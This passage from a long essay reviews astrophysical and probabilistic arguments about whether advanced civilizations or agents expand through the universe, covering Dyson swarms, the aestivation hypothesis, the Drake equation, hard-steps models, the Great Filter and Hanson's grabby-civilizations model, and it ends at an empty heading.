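An agent that was still active could prevent this fairly easily, for example by steering the collectors with the pressure of starlight. Lacki considers collectors at the Earth's distance from the Sun that weigh one tonne per square metre. Sunlight could change their speed by about 140 metres per second every thousand years. Correcting an orbit that has become 1 percent out of round takes a change of about 300 metres per second, and in a system like ours the disturbances take tens of thousands of years to build up. The agent could also remove the planets. Taking apart a planet like the Earth would use a few days of the Sun's energy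 output, and ejecting one like Jupiter would use a few decades.

Collisions are therefore a good explanation for why astronomers see no ruins, but a poor one for why they see no working swarms, because the agents in the expansion claim would have strong reasons to maintain what they built. If they removed planets to protect their swarms, those planets would still be missing after the swarms were gone. Vidal and colleagues note that astronomers have found more than 6,000 planets around other stars, so no wave of expansion has cleared the planets from most of the systems near us.

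### Waiting for a colder universe

An agent might also take control of a galaxy and then do almost nothing for a very long time, waiting for the universe to cool so that it can compute more with the same energy. The microwave background, the coldest widely available place to send heat, gets colder as the universe expands. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that in about 1.4 trillion years it will fall below 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Faint radiation caused by the accelerating expansion will keep the universe from getting any colder. By Landauer's formula, a joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today.

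Sandberg and colleagues suggest that older civilizations may have expanded, secured their resources and gone dormant until the universe is colder. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers. It requires civilizations that matured long before ours, could spread widely and could defend what they held. They would also need enough coordination to stop their own members from using the energy early. Machines left on guard could prevent newcomers from taking it.

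The factor of 10³⁰ is an upper limit. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, quantum effects cause more memory errors than heat does, so further cooling helps less. The universe will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years, when a joule will support roughly 300 million times as much computation as it does now. Even that would be a huge gain from waiting, and it weakens the case for expansion, since an agent with modest goals could meet them by waiting at home.

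Astronomers can test the hypothesis because it predicts that dormant agents should prevent any large, permanent loss of the resources they are saving. They could let stars burn, since stars lose only 0.07 percent of their mass-energy that way. But colliding galaxies can fling large amounts of dark matter into intergalactic space, so agents that valued dark matter as a source of energy should move galaxies out of each other's way. Moving a galaxy over the course of a billion years would give off about 500 trillion times as much power as the Sun, and nobody has seen anything like it. Any dormant agents nearby must therefore place little value on that dark matter.

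Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the reason for waiting. Charles Bennett, a physicist, helped found the theory of reversible computing, which avoids erasing information wherever possible. The three argue that the energy Landauer's principle requires for erasing a bit depends on the temperature of the sky only if the computer has to send its heat there. Erasing a bit moves disorder out of the computer's memory, and the universe today is full of things not yet in equilibrium that can absorb it.

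For example, an engine running between a hot block and a cold block can power a computer, and the cold block can absorb the computer's heat. This works until both blocks reach the same temperature. How many bits the computer can erase depends on how far the blocks were from equilibrium at the start. The sky's temperature makes no difference, so the agent gains nothing by waiting for it to cool.

Waiting pays only once an agent controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference within it. The only difference left to exploit is then between that matter and the sky. If the matter is β times as hot as the sky, the number of bits the agent can erase is proportional to

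β − 1 − ln β

which is about 94 when β is 100 and about 992 when β is 1,000. An agent at this stage does much better by waiting for the sky to cool. But the present universe, with its burning stars, is nowhere near that stage.

Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling sky is another reason to expand. An agent could build containers, even from cold, inert matter, to trap some of today's background radiation and use it as an extra place to put disorder. They caution that their model treats the background as an unlimited heat sink, an assumption that may not hold in the far future.

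Bennett and colleagues' argument defeats the case for dormancy, but it doesn't bring back the prediction of a warm glow. An ordinary Dyson swarm radiates its waste heat into space at around 300 kelvin. The researchers compare releasing heat too early to eating the seed corn, and their ideal agent would keep as much of its waste heat as possible in matter it controlled. By the same logic, it should want to put out the stars, which send nearly all of their light into space unused. It might also compute slowly, because a reversible computer wastes less energy per step at lower speeds.

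### Which designs could escape the surveys

These designs differ in how much of a trace they would leave:

| Design | Appearance from afar | Existing limits |
|---|---|---|
| Warm swarms around nearly all stars | Bright near 10 microns, dim in visible light | Fewer than 1 galaxy in 33,000 |
| Swarms at 10 to 100 kelvin | Missing starlight, with heat that resembles cold dust | Weak |
| Swarms hotter than about 600 kelvin | Extra light in the near infrared | Weak |
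| Warm swarms around stars dimmer than the Sun | Nearly normal colours, with a faint infrared glow | Strong for a few dozen old galaxies, weak for spirals |
| Stars put out and their gas stored | Normal gravity, little light or heat | About 3% of nearby disk galaxies if a quarter of the light remains, very weak if none does |
| Black holes fed slowly, with stars left burning | A natural galaxy | None |
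| Dormant agents, with stars left burning | A natural galaxy | None |

Cold swarms and extinguished stars are the most serious objections to treating missing heat as evidence against expansion. Agents could use either method to take the energy of stars and spread without limit while producing little or none of the heat that most surveys look for. But their galaxies would lose starlight, so these methods could explain missing heat only in galaxies that astronomers have overlooked or mistaken for dusty ones, not in the many galaxies whose stars shine normally.

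Designs that leave no trace are consistent with only part of the claim. An agent that holds a galaxy but lets its stars burn has spread and may control a vast amount of matter, but it isn't capturing stellar energy. We would also need to explain why it leaves that energy unused. The 0.07 percent that a star radiates is small compared with what a black hole could yield, but far more than the energy needed to build a thin swarm.

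The choice of design can explain the missing heat by itself only if nearly all expanding agents choose a hidden one. Sandberg and colleagues accept that a single unusual civilization could undermine such an explanation, but they argue that the first civilization to spread through a region could impose its policy on later ones. In that case, the 100,000 galaxies in the largest survey might reflect the decisions of only a few agents.

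## Probability models: is intelligent life rare, or is expansion rare?

A galaxy can look natural because its inhabitants hide their engineering well, or because it has never had any inhabitants. The surveys limit only the product of two unknown numbers, the expansion probability q and the average number λ of civilizations per galaxy that have reached humanity's present stage.

### A survey of 100,000 galaxies as an example

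Take the survey by Griffith and colleagues, which found no galaxy with an α above 0.85 among about 100,000. Suppose that every expander captures more than that share of its galaxy's starlight and releases it as warm waste heat, and that the light has had time to reach us. The expected number of detections is then 100,000 × λ × q, and the chance of finding none is

P(silence) = e^(−100,000 λq)

If λ is 1, finding no such galaxies is reasonably likely only when q is about one in 100,000 or less. With a q of one in 10,000, the survey should have found about ten, and the chance of finding none is one in 22,000.

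Suppose that λ is equally likely to fall within any of the 33 powers of ten between 10⁻³⁰ and 10³ (a log-uniform distribution). If q is 1, the survey will almost certainly find nothing when λ is well below 10⁻⁵, and almost certainly find something when λ is well above it. About 25 of the 33 powers of ten lie below that point, and the exact chance of finding nothing is 0.75. If q is 0.01, the dividing point rises to 10⁻³ and the chance of finding nothing rises to 0.81.

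The likelihood ratio between these two values of q is only 1.08, so someone who began with even odds would now give q = 1 a probability of 48 percent. Beliefs about λ change much more. If q is 1, the chance that λ exceeds 10⁻⁵ falls from 24 percent to less than half a percent.

The table adds a narrower range for λ, from one civilization per thousand galaxies to a thousand per galaxy.

| Belief about λ | Chance of silence if q = 1 | If q = 0.01 | If q = 0.00001 |
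|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 10⁻³⁰ to 10³ | 75% | 81% | 90% |
| Anywhere from 10⁻³ to 10³ | Almost 0 | 1.6% | 46% |
| Exactly 1 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 37% |

These figures would change if agents took less starlight. At an α of 25 percent, the tests by Curtis and colleagues provide the equivalent of only 112 galaxies. The two chances for the widest range become 84 and 90 percent, and if λ is 1, q could be as high as 2.7 percent.

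So what the silence tells us about expansion depends mainly on whether λ could be extremely small.

### Uncertainty in the Drake equation

The usual way to estimate the number of civilizations is an equation that the astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961:

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

Here N is the number of civilizations in the Milky Way that we could detect at any one time. R* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p the share of stars with planets, and n_e the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. f_l is the share of habitable planets on which life begins, f_i the share of those on which intelligence evolves, and f_c the share of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years they stay detectable.

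Many people who put their best guess for each factor into the equation get a large N. The conflict between these estimates and the lack of any visible sign of other civilizations is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues in 1950 where everybody was.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the paradox comes from treating guesses as certain. In their example, the chance of a civilization arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion, or an average of 100 civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy is then about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range, 21 percent of the simulated galaxies are empty.

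Both methods give the same average of 100 civilizations per galaxy. In the second, a minority of very crowded galaxies pulls the average up, while in many others a few low factors make the product tiny. The average can therefore be large even when there is a good chance that a given galaxy has no civilizations.

They first applied this to the real equation by collecting published estimates of each factor and combining them at random. The median N was 100, but N fell below 1 in 30 percent of the combinations and below 10⁻¹⁰ in 10 percent. They take N below 1 to mean that we are alone in the galaxy, and N below 10⁻¹⁰ to mean that we are alone in the observable universe.

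"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" bases its second calculation on Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's own judgement of how uncertain each factor is. Most of the ranges are moderate. For example, f_i runs from 0.001 to 1, and L from 100 years to ten billion. The range for f_l is far wider. They calculate it from the expected number of times life begins on a habitable planet while conditions allow it. This number has a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten, so about a third of the distribution lies outside the range from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 10⁵⁰. In roughly half of the distribution life is close to certain on every suitable planet, and in most of the rest it almost never starts.

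The range is so wide because life may have needed a specific combination of many molecular parts. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of parts, so modest uncertainty about how complex the first living thing had to be produces enormous uncertainty about how often it would form by chance. For example, a medium-sized protein would need far more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe to find its folded shape by random search. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected those that do, but there was no evolution before life began.

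With these ranges, the mean of N is 27 million and the median is 0.32. The chance that we are alone in the galaxy is 52 percent, and the chance that we are alone in the observable universe is 38 percent.

Drake's N leaves out civilizations that have already disappeared, while λ includes them. If a galaxy has one civilization at a time and each lasts a million years, about 10,000 will have arisen in ten billion years. Any of these could have launched probes before it died out. A low N therefore doesn't guarantee a low λ, although both must be tiny if life almost never begins.

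### What silence does to each factor

Sandberg and colleagues then calculated how different kinds of silence should change these probabilities:

| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization found at 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| None of 100,000 galaxies has lost over 85% of its starlight | 66% | 54% |
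| No settlement has ever reached our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The fourth row uses the survey by Griffith and colleagues. For this calculation, they assumed a 50 percent chance that capturing a galaxy's starlight is possible and, if it is, a 1 percent chance that any given civilization succeeds. On these assumptions, silence is always at least half as likely in a crowded universe as in an empty one. The survey can therefore at most double the odds that we are alone, and it nearly doubles them. The much larger change in the last row comes from a formula that has no term for civilizations that do not expand.

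The lack of detections lowers the estimate of f_l, the fraction of suitable planets where life arises, far more than that of any other factor. After the galaxy survey, the median f_l drops from 0.64 to 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, while the median L, the time a civilization stays detectable, drops only from 1 million to 900,000 years. f_l changes most because it was by far the least certain factor, so very low values were already plausible. The paper concludes that the lack of detections mainly suggests that life is rare, and gives us very little reason to expect our own extinction or to think interstellar travel impossible.

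This somewhat helps the expansion claim, since it explains the silence without assuming that advanced agents stay at home. But it isn't evidence that they expand, because the calculation assumed the chance of expansion. They accept that their conclusion could change if the uncertainty about the past factors were less than seven powers of ten, or if f_c turned out to be radically uncertain. The same would apply to q, because if we have no idea whether one civilization in ten or one in a trillion expands, silence should lower our estimate of q as well.

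### How small the chance of life could be

The result depends almost entirely on f_l. When Sandberg and colleagues set every other factor to its most optimistic published value, they still found a 32 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The lowest values they allow for the other six factors multiply to 10⁻⁵, so N can fall below 10⁻¹⁰, the level at which we would probably be alone in the observable universe, only if f_l is below 10⁻⁵. If life is certain to start on at least one suitable planet in 100,000, their 38 percent figure drops to zero.

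One objection is that the method is biased toward an empty universe. A fraction can't exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily small, so extra uncertainty tends to make an empty universe look more likely. For example, unfamiliar chemistry might provide additional routes to life, which ought to raise f_l, but a modeller who treats those routes as another unknown and widens the range will lower f_l. Early chemistry may also have had unidentified catalysts, which would make random protein folding a poor comparison.

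The reply is that nobody has demonstrated a reliable route to life, and until someone does, we can't exclude very small values. That seems enough to show that an empty universe shouldn't surprise us, but it doesn't establish a particular figure such as 38 percent, which reflects a judgement about how wide the range should be.

Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, show how much the choice of distribution matters. If we treat every value of f_l between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the chance that it lies below 10⁻⁵⁰ is 10⁻⁵⁰. They think this makes such small values far too unlikely, because life might well have required the chance assembly of one long RNA molecule. A log-uniform distribution gives these values much more probability, but it needs a lower limit, and they admit that their choice of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is somewhat arbitrary.

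Kipping and Lewis (2024) argue in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* that no sensible lower limit currently exists. They use a thought experiment from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, in which a chemist drops an unknown compound into many beakers of water. We should expect it to dissolve in nearly all of them or almost none, since any other result would require the compound to be finely balanced between dissolving and not dissolving.

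They apply the same reasoning to planets. If technological species arise at a rate b on each empty planet and die out at a rate d on each occupied one, the share of occupied planets settles at

F = (b/d) / (1 + b/d)

If b/d could lie anywhere across many powers of ten, F is nearly always close to 0 or close to 1. They reject values close to 1 because Earth had no technological species for most of its history and we see no sign that such species are everywhere. That leaves a nearly empty universe or a narrow range of values in between. If b/d were 10⁻³⁰, an example they consider, a search of all 100 billion stars in a galaxy would have a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of success.

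The formula assumes that the number of species has reached a balance, which a wave of settlement in progress would upset. It also treats our lack of knowledge as if it were a spread of real possibilities. Still, it shows why the lower limit matters. If we extend the widest range in the worked example down to 10⁻³⁰⁰, the chance of silence is 97 percent for q = 1 and 98 percent for q = 0.01. Greater uncertainty about how rarely life begins therefore makes a silent sky weaker evidence about q.

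*The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (Lacki 2016) proposes a distribution that covers even smaller probabilities, down to 10 to the power of −10¹²². It gives about the same weight to the range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ as to the range from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Lacki reasons that we don't know how many separate conditions intelligence requires, and each extra condition multiplies the probability by another small number. The distribution favours the conclusion that we are isolated, but Lacki warns against being confident in it.

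### Hard steps in the history of life

To do better than this, we need evidence about λ that doesn't come from the sky. Our own existence is little help, because observers will always find that intelligent life arose on their own planet, however rare it is. But the time it took to arise here may be informative.

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that humans appeared after a large part of the Earth's habitable lifetime had passed, though well before its end. This is a coincidence, because evolution and the ageing of stars are unrelated and there is no obvious reason why they should take similar amounts of time. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should have appeared early. If it usually takes far longer, most planets never produce it, and the few that do tend to produce it late. Carter therefore concluded that intelligence is rare.

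In Carter's model, intelligence requires several hard steps, each of which would usually take longer than the time available. The economist Robin Hanson illustrates such steps in *The Great Filter* (1998) with a puzzle about locks. You have an hour to open five combination locks in order, by trial and error. On average, they would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so you will almost always fail. In the rare cases when you succeed, the first two locks take about their usual time, the third takes 0.20 hours on average, and the last two take 0.24 hours each, with another 0.24 left at the end. You couldn't tell from these times that the fifth lock is ten times as hard as the fourth.

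In general, if there are n hard steps and a habitable period of length T, the chance of completing them by time t rises as tⁿ. On planets where intelligence does arise, the average time left over is

T / (n + 1)

Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953, as Hanson, Martin and colleagues note in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). A human cell usually needs six or seven unlikely mutations to become cancerous, and the risk rises with age as the model predicts. This match supports the mathematics but doesn't show whether evolution on Earth had hard steps.

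Carter initially expected the Earth to remain habitable for about another five billion years, which suggested one or two hard steps. Later climate models reduced the time left for complex life to about one billion years, and Carter raised the number of steps in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). These estimates are rough. Hanson and colleagues get 3.9 steps from the 1.1 billion years they think remain, but 12.5 from the 0.4 billion years that passed before life appeared.

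In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) quantified the argument using four transitions, which were the origin of life, the origin of complex (eukaryotic) cells, sexual reproduction, and human intelligence. They allowed the expected time for each to range from a few minutes to ten billion billion years, with equal weight on every power of ten. They then updated these estimates using dates from the fossil record, correcting for the fact that no one would exist to study the record if any transition had happened too late.

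The table shows their estimates, before and after using the dates, of the probability that the chance of intelligence arising on an Earth-like planet exceeds each threshold.

| Transitions in the model | Above 1% | Above 1 in 10¹² | Above 1 in 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and intelligence | 42% → 2.6% | 66% → 25% | 94% → 68% |
| Also complex cells | 27% → 0.2% | 51% → 6% | 84% → 30% |
| Also sexual reproduction | 18% → 0.03% | 39% → 1.4% | 71% → 11% |

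With all four transitions included, 89 percent of the weight falls on chances below one in 10²⁴ per planet. Even a galaxy with 100 billion Earth-like planets would then have a λ below 10⁻¹³, and a survey of 100,000 galaxies would find nothing, regardless of q.

The fossil dates count strongly against fast transitions, because a step that usually takes ten million years is unlikely to take a billion. But they can't distinguish slow steps from extremely slow ones. A step that usually takes a trillion years and one that usually takes a billion times longer look the same on the few planets where they happened in time. The weight this result gives to extremely small chances therefore depends on how slow a transition the researchers were willing to consider at the start.

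They tested this by lowering the upper limit. With three transitions, it would have to fall to about 40 billion years before even a tenth of the weight went to chances above 10 percent. They consider such a low limit unreasonable. (Two of the four researchers, Sandberg and Drexler, also wrote the study of the Drake equation, so the two results partly reflect the same judgement about how rare life might be.)

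### Challenges to the hard-steps model

Mills, Macalady and colleagues argue in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) that there may have been no hard steps. Scientists usually suspect a hard step when something seems to have evolved only once, but there are other explanations.

One is that the evidence of other cases has disappeared. Biologists long thought that the ancestors of algae and plants were the only complex cells to turn a captured bacterium into machinery for photosynthesis. They now know that an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something similar around 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about them.

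Another explanation is that the first organisms to use a new way of living may prevent anything similar from evolving again, either by taking all the available space and food or by changing the environment. For example, life probably began without oxygen in the air, and photosynthesis later added it.

Mills and colleagues also explain why we appeared so late. Complex cells and animals need oxygen, and there was too little of it for roughly the first half of Earth's history. Humans need more than half of today's level, which became reliably available only about 400 million years ago, in the last 9 percent of that history. On this view, the slow rise of oxygen delayed each transition, which then came fairly soon after conditions allowed it. Hanson noted in 1998 that the first fossils of large complex cells coincide with a rise in oxygen, so their date may not mark a hard step.

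They don't claim to have disproved Carter's model. Their alternative also requires the rise of oxygen to be likely. In some models, it would eventually have happened once photosynthesis had evolved. If it was unlikely, the hard steps would be geological instead of biological, and intelligence could still be rare.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had also considered oxygen. They ran a version of their model in which land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen was high, and intelligence could not evolve until there were land vertebrates. This made fast transitions much more plausible, but more than 60 percent of the weight still fell on chances below one in 10¹². That weight comes largely from the very slow transitions they allowed at the start, so it isn't a strong answer to someone who doubts such slow transitions are realistic.

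A third explanation for the scarcity of intelligence, called neocatastrophism, is that catastrophes repeatedly set life back. But *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* proposes that catastrophes could make a hard step happen sooner when it competes with an easier transition that leads to a dead end.

The Self-Indication Assumption may be the most serious threat to the conclusion. It favours hypotheses with more observers like us, and would therefore raise the probability of fast transitions.

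If we set these arguments about observers aside, Mills and colleagues give good reasons not to treat the timing of evolution as strong evidence that λ is tiny. But weakening that evidence doesn't show that intelligence is common. λ could still lie anywhere in the very wide range we started with, so we can infer little about q from the silence.

Finding a second form of life that started independently would narrow that range by ruling out the extremely slow rates for the origin of life. Red dwarfs can last a hundred times as long as the Sun. Under Carter's model, if their planets were as suitable as ours, life would be at least 10,000 times more likely to complete the hard steps there. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that planets around red dwarfs are very poor places for complex life.

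### The Great Filter

The Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever makes the path from dead matter to a visible, expanding civilization so improbable. The steps he listed run from a suitable star system through simple cells, complex cells, sex, animals and tool use to humanity's present stage, and end with a "colonization explosion". Biologists had plausible accounts of why each past step might be fairly easy, and technological optimists had them for the last step. Hanson argued that at least one of these accounts must be wrong, because we see no such civilizations.

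If the filter is behind us, λ is small, and humanity has already been extraordinarily lucky. If it is ahead of us, q is small, and we are unlikely to spread through space. Hanson thought that standard views gave our descendants more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so. If civilizations in general had that chance, the survey of 100,000 galaxies would imply a λ below about 0.03, or fewer than one civilization for every 33 galaxies.

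The Great Filter doesn't require past steps to have been hard, although Mills and colleagues write that it depends on the hard-steps model. If every past step was easy, λ is large, and the survey implies that very few civilizations expand and capture most of their galaxy's starlight. Disproving the hard-steps model would imply that the filter is ahead of us, or suggest that expanders are harder to see than we assumed.

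This is why Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, hoped that probes would find no life on Mars. If life had started independently on two planets in one solar system, it would probably be common throughout the galaxy, and the filter would have to come later. More complex Martian life would be worse news, because it would show that more of the past steps were easy. In the worked example, such a discovery could raise the lower end of the range for λ and so make the silence stronger evidence against q = 1, though finding only bacteria would leave it uncertain how hard the later steps were.

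Verendel and Häggström tested this argument using three probabilities: that simple life begins, that it leads to a civilization like ours, and that the civilization expands (q). When they treated the three as independent, finding simple life elsewhere lowered the expected value of q, as Bostrom feared. When they assumed that all three were equal, on the grounds that some universes are generally better than others at producing complex things, the discovery raised it. They consider that assumption too extreme, but the result shows that finding simple life wouldn't necessarily be bad news. Sandberg and colleagues examined two narrower links between the probabilities, the spread of life from planet to planet and gamma-ray bursts, and found only modest effects.

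A filter ahead of us would have to be remarkably reliable. Bostrom points out that asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes are poor candidates, because some civilizations would be lucky enough to escape them. A better candidate is a technology that almost every civilization discovers and almost none survives. (A takeover by artificial intelligence would qualify only if the AI also failed to expand.)

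A small q could therefore mean that civilizations destroy themselves before they build anything capable of crossing space, or that they build highly capable agents that choose not to expand. Only the second would contradict the expansion claim. If only one civilization in 100,000 survived long enough to build a highly capable agent, q would be at most 0.00001, even if every such agent set out to fill its galaxy.

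## Models of expanding civilizations and observer selection

Astronomers who search galaxies for waste heat assume they would see an expanding civilization before it arrived. If its probes can cross between galaxies at close to the speed of light, astronomers often wouldn't see it in time, because the probes would follow close behind the first light from their departure. And if expanding civilizations prevent new ones from arising in the space they occupy, civilizations like ours can arise only where no expanding civilization has arrived yet. Observers like us may therefore see an empty sky even in a universe that expanding civilizations have half filled. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can exist only under certain conditions.

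### Why fast expanders are rarely visible

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, give a simple version of Olson's cosmology for this problem. Expanders start independently at random places. Each spreads in every direction at a speed v, given as a fraction of light speed, and occupies every galaxy it reaches. It stops only where it meets another expander or where the accelerating expansion of the universe puts galaxies out of reach. Olson and Ord assume that all expanders have the same speed, reasoning that they all face the same practical limits.

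The appearance rate A is the number of expanders that start per billion years in a cube of space a billion light-years on a side. (Olson and Ord write it as α, but α is used above for the covering fraction.) A applies to the most favourable period of cosmic history. The rate was lower earlier, because there were fewer Earth-like planets and evolution takes several billion years.

Now take all the expanders that started at one particular moment in the past. Light from that moment has travelled some distance r, so we can see the expanders that started within r of us. Their probes have travelled only v × r. A sphere of that radius has v³ times the volume of the larger one, so a share v³ of these expanders would already be here. At half the speed of light, that is one in eight. At nine tenths, it is 73 percent. (The expansion of the universe stretches both distances equally, so the shares stay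 the same.)

Adding up the larger spheres over the whole of cosmic history, with more weight on favourable periods, gives a number s, which is about 1,268 in these units. On average, light from A × s expanders has had time to reach any given place, and A × v³ × s of them have arrived in person. Because the starts are random and independent, the chance that none has arrived, which is also the share of space still unoccupied, is

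unoccupied share = exp(−A v³ s)

and the average number of expanders visible from an unoccupied place is

visible expanders = A (1 − v³) s

If A v³ s = 1, expanders hold 63 percent of space, the other 37 percent is still free, and the number of visible expanders is 1/v³ − 1.

| Speed (fraction of light speed) | Average number visible | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 999 | Almost 0 |
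| 0.5 | 7 | 0.09% |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 69% |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 97% |

If civilizations expanded at 99 percent of the speed of light, nearly all observers in regions they had not reached would see no sign of them, but at half the speed of light, nearly all would see several expanding civilizations. Slow expansion is therefore consistent with an empty sky only if expanding civilizations are rare. For example, if civilizations expanding at half the speed of light occupied about 10 percent of space, an observer would see 0.7 of them on average and have a 50 percent chance of seeing none.

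"Visible" here means only that their light has reached us. Most of these expanders would be billions of light-years away, much farther than the galaxies in most waste-heat surveys.

### What nearby galaxies can tell us

The surveyed galaxies are typically about 300 million light-years away. A civilization expanding from that distance at half the speed of light would be visible to us for about 300 million years before it reached us. At 90 percent of light speed, it would be visible for 33 million years, and at 99 percent, for 3 million.

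The same arithmetic applies to an expander that started much further away and has since spread into the surveyed region. If astronomers saw its front 300 million light-years away, moving at half the speed of light, it would reach us in 300 million years. An empty survey out to that distance therefore shows that no front moving at that speed will reach us in the next 300 million years. At nine tenths of light speed, the period falls to 33 million years. Both periods are short compared with the billions of years in which expanders could have started.

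The survey's 100,000 galaxies count as separate trials only if civilizations stay within their own galaxies, because a single expanding civilization could otherwise spread through the whole region. The null results from nearby galaxies are therefore evidence mainly about civilizations that expand slowly or stop after filling one galaxy. Lacki's search for cold blackboxes reached 2.3 billion light-years but would have missed warm swarms. Light from that distance would reach us about 260 million years before an expansion front that left at the same time and moved at nine tenths of light speed.

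For fast expanders, the fact that none has reached us is a tighter constraint than the absence of visible astroengineering. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) calculates how few expanders would be enough to fill the universe. His model has three quantities: the rate at which galaxies produce expanders, the expanders' speed, and the earliest date at which they can start. If they move at a tenth of light speed and could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe is full by now if about one galaxy in a million has ever produced one. Close to light speed, one in a billion is enough. In this model, a rate ten times as high raises the occupied share from 50 percent to 99.9 percent, so the universe would be about half full only within a fairly narrow range of rates.

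Kipping points out that even if expanders had filled 99.999 percent of an infinite universe, there would still be gaps, and anyone at our stage would live in one. Our survival in a gap therefore doesn't by itself show that expanders are rare. Whether it counts as evidence that they are depends on how we should reason about observers, which we can't settle by astronomical observation.

Kipping and Lewis note that a mostly filled universe with an empty neighbourhood is hard to reconcile with the cosmological principle, the working assumption that our surroundings resemble the universe at large. They add that astronomers could test the idea by observing very distant regions. Even if a civilization 3 billion light-years away expanded towards us at nine tenths of light speed, light from the start of its expansion would reach us more than 300 million years before it did.

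### Hanson's model of grabby civilizations

Hanson and colleagues fitted a similar model to data in 2021. They distinguish loud civilizations, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they hold, from quiet ones, which lack at least one of these traits. They call the loud ones grabby, and in the model these die out only if another grabby civilization displaces them.

The model grew out of the question of why we appeared so early. If intelligence requires several hard steps, it should arise most often around small, long-lived stars. Hanson and colleagues calculate that in that case more than 99 percent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Grabby civilizations would explain our early date, because once they have filled the universe, civilizations like ours can no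 longer arise.

One of the model's three parameters is the power n in the hard-steps formula tⁿ, which the model applies to whole regions instead of single planets. The timing of events in Earth's history suggests that n is about 6, though values from 3 to 12 are plausible.

Hanson and colleagues use the present date to estimate the overall rate at which grabby civilizations appear. They assume that humanity has some chance of producing a grabby civilization within about ten million years, and that our place and time are not unusual for such an event. The present is then roughly a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations start. They argue that this holds even if humans never expand. Similarly, someone on a strange planet who can tell that they could jump 1.3 metres has learned something about its gravity, even if they never jump.

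The third number is the expansion speed, which they estimated from the absence of visible civilizations in our sky. They placed possible origins of civilizations at random in a simulated box of space, drew each origin's date from the power law, and deleted any origin in a region that an earlier civilization had already reached. For each remaining origin, they checked whether its inhabitants would see another civilization's territory. Changing the speed or the timescale only rescales the pattern, so a modest number of simulations covers every case.

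In Hanson and colleagues' model, the visible territories of expanding civilizations nearly always look larger than the full Moon, so they assume we would have noticed one. That we see none is strong evidence against expansion at less than about a third of the speed of light, and they estimate that civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

With these numbers, grabby civilizations already hold 40 to 50 percent of the universe. There is about one for every million galaxies, counting dwarf galaxies, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expanded too, they would meet another grabby civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. On this model, it is no surprise that the nearest 300 million light-years look natural.

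### How many quiet civilizations there could be

If each quiet civilization has a probability q of becoming grabby, there are roughly 1/q quiet civilizations for every grabby one. Hanson and colleagues calculated how high this ratio must be before we should expect even one other quiet civilization in various places, assuming n = 6.

| Where the quiet civilization is | Quiet civilizations needed per grabby one |
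|---|---|
| Anywhere, and active when the light now reaching us left it | Over 1,000 |
| In the Milky Way, at any time up to now | Over 10,000 |
| In the Milky Way, and active now | Over 10 million |

The first and last rows assume that a quiet civilization lasts a million years. If it lasts only 100,000 years, the ratio must be ten times as high. The figures also assume expansion at nearly the speed of light. At half that speed, they fall by a factor of four or eight.

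If q is near 1, quiet civilizations are so rare that the expected number ever to have lived in the Milky Way, apart from us, is less than 0.0001. Searches of individual stars and surveys of nearby galaxies should then both find nothing, even though nearly every civilization expands. The claim that civilizations expand is therefore consistent with both null results, but only if civilizations are extremely rare and those that expand do so fast. A co-author of the paper polled Twitter users on humanity's prospects, and the median answer implied a q of about 40 percent, which is still far too high for us to expect another civilization in our galaxy.

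This also means that finding the remains of one quiet civilization elsewhere in the Milky Way could greatly weaken the claim. By the model's figures, the chance that such a civilization ever existed is below one in 10,000 if q is 1, but about 63 percent if q is one in 10,000. The discovery would therefore favour the lower value by a factor of more than 6,000. It would not show whether the other civilizations died out or built advanced agents that stayed at home.

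### Problems with the model

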